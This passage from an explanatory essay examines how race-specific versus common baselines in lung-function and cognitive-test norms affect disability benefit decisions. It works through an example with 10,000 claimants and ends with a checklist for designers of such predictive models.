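Lung function equations are a well-documented case of group baselines in decisions about money and work. They can affect the disability ratings and job requirements described earlier, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that they can also affect insurance premiums. Race-specific baselines have sometimes protected Black workers. In 1978 the US workplace safety regulator required a race-specific factor in tests of cotton workers so that employers would not turn away healthy Black applicants for low scores.

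The newer, race-free equations still contain an assumption about race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compared the expected values for adults in a US health survey under the old and new equations. For Black adults, the new value lay 62 per cent of the way from the old Black value to the old white one. Using the new equations therefore amounts to assuming that harmful surroundings caused 62 per cent of the gap and that the other 38 per cent was harmless. An earlier estimate by the same team attributed only about 26 per cent to social conditions. The same calculation applies to any common baseline. In the two-group example, a pooled sample with 15 per cent of its members from B has a mean 85 per cent of the way from B's mean to A's, and equal weighting puts it halfway.

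American health systems used a risk model to choose patients for extra care. The model excluded race, but it predicted future spending as a stand-in for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were.

The choice of label or input can matter in models used for government benefits. The US Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to select disability applications for fast approval. Its regulations describe these as claims in which the agency is highly likely to find the applicant disabled, so the model predicts the agency's own decisions. Any norms that examiners use to interpret memory tests can affect the model through those decisions. The model can speed up a claim but cannot reject one, which limits the harm. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a model to choose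 childcare benefit claims for checking, and one input was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that this was discriminatory and fined the tax authority in 2021.

### Ten thousand claimants

Suppose 5,000 people from each group in the two-group example claim a benefit for cognitive impairment, and 10 per cent of the claimants in each group are really impaired. The table compares four rules. The third uses A's norms for everyone but lowers the cut-off to about 32, so that the agency approves as many claims as it would with separate baselines. The fourth also uses A's norms, but sends everyone who scores between 30 and 35 for a full examination, which we assume for simplicity is always right.

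| Rule | A: false positives | A: missed cases | B: false positives | B: missed cases | Claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common baseline, cut-off 35 | 301 | 250 | 714 | 154 | about 1,610 |
| Each group's own baseline | 301 | 250 | 301 | 250 | about 1,100 |
| Common baseline, cut-off about 32 | 167 | 306 | 447 | 207 | about 1,100 |
| Common baseline, with full examination from 30 to 35 | 102 | 250 | 301 | 154 | about 1,000 |

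Giving group B its own baseline instead of the common one removes 413 false positives and adds 96 missed cases. These are the same 509 people whose labels depended on the norms in the training example.

Under the third rule, which keeps the budget fixed, the agency finds 487 of the 1,000 impaired people, almost as many as the 500 it finds with separate baselines. But 56 more impaired people in A go without the benefit, and 43 more in B receive it. The baseline mainly affects which group receives the money, and people who debate only accuracy would overlook this.

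The fourth rule gives B the lower of its two false-positive figures and the lower of its two missed-case figures, without using anyone's race. It requires full examinations for only 803 claimants, or 8 per cent. In practice, some examinations will be wrong, and the examiner must not use the disputed norms to settle a case. Jerjes and Harding propose a similar "gray zone" around cut-offs for memory tests, with a second assessment for people who fall inside it.

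### Checks for a designer

A designer should write down the target before collecting data. Whether a person has lost ability and whether they can work are separate questions that need different comparisons, and predicting past awards answers neither. The target also determines whether an accuracy test is relevant. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately unrealistic lung equation that gave the same expected volume for every adult, regardless of age, sex or height. It predicted death within ten years better than the real equations did, with a C statistic of 0.787, against 0.640 for the race-free equation and 0.604 for the race-specific one. Older people have smaller lung volumes and die sooner, so its results partly reflected age. It would be useless for deciding how much lung function a miner had lost.

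The agency should next look for a personal baseline. It can ask on the application form whether the claimant has ever taken a cognitive test, and it can request school or army records with her consent. The model should then use the change from the earlier result and rely on norms only for people without one. Because people with well-kept records tend to be better off, the agency should report errors separately for claimants with and without an earlier score.

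For each label, the designer should find out who made the decision, in which year and with which norms, and recalculate the label from the raw results if they survive. If they do not, dropping the affected years is safer than training on them. The designer should also check that each group includes both ill and healthy people, which would have exposed the problem with the Mandarin recordings.

The agency should then publish the number of false positives and missed cases in each group under every baseline it considered, as in the table above. To estimate the missed cases, it would need to examine some of the people the model rejected. If it used separate baselines and gave full examinations to 400 randomly chosen rejected claimants from B, it would find about 22 impaired people, which would put the number of missed cases in B at about 250, give or take 100. Jerjes and Harding would also count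 the people who could not complete the test, such as the impaired multilingual speakers whom the British speech study had to leave out.

Many agencies do not record race. Wastvedt and colleagues show how to estimate each group's error rates using surname and address to estimate the probability that a person belongs to it. Each person counts towards the group in proportion to that probability. For example, a model might reject one ill claimant who has a 0.9 probability of being in group B and approve another who has a 0.3 probability. The estimated share of B's ill claimants that it misses is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. The estimate is biased if the probabilities are wrong more often for rejected people than for approved ones, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend reporting a range.

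Claimants should know which baseline the agency used. A useful letter would show a member of B her scores on the common norms (33) and on her group's norms (38), the cut-off (35), and which score decided her claim. Nobody gave the football players this information. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that, in a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 88 per cent were comfortable with the use of race in a medical algorithm if their doctor explained why. Only 47 per cent were comfortable with the use of a postcode, against 75 per cent for race, so replacing race with neighbourhood may not win people's trust. The survey concerned medical care, and people may be less tolerant when the score decides a payment.

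Finally, the agency should keep the raw answers, the model version and the baseline for every claim. The NFL rescoring and the correction of kidney patients' waiting times were possible only because the original results were still on file. This is harder with a speech model, because the agency would have to keep the recordings themselves. The Japanese system turned each interview into 512 numbers that have no meaning on their own, and an agency that kept only those numbers could not rescore the interview with a better model. Keeping voice recordings puts claimants' privacy at risk, so the agency would have to protect the recordings for as long as a claimant could appeal.
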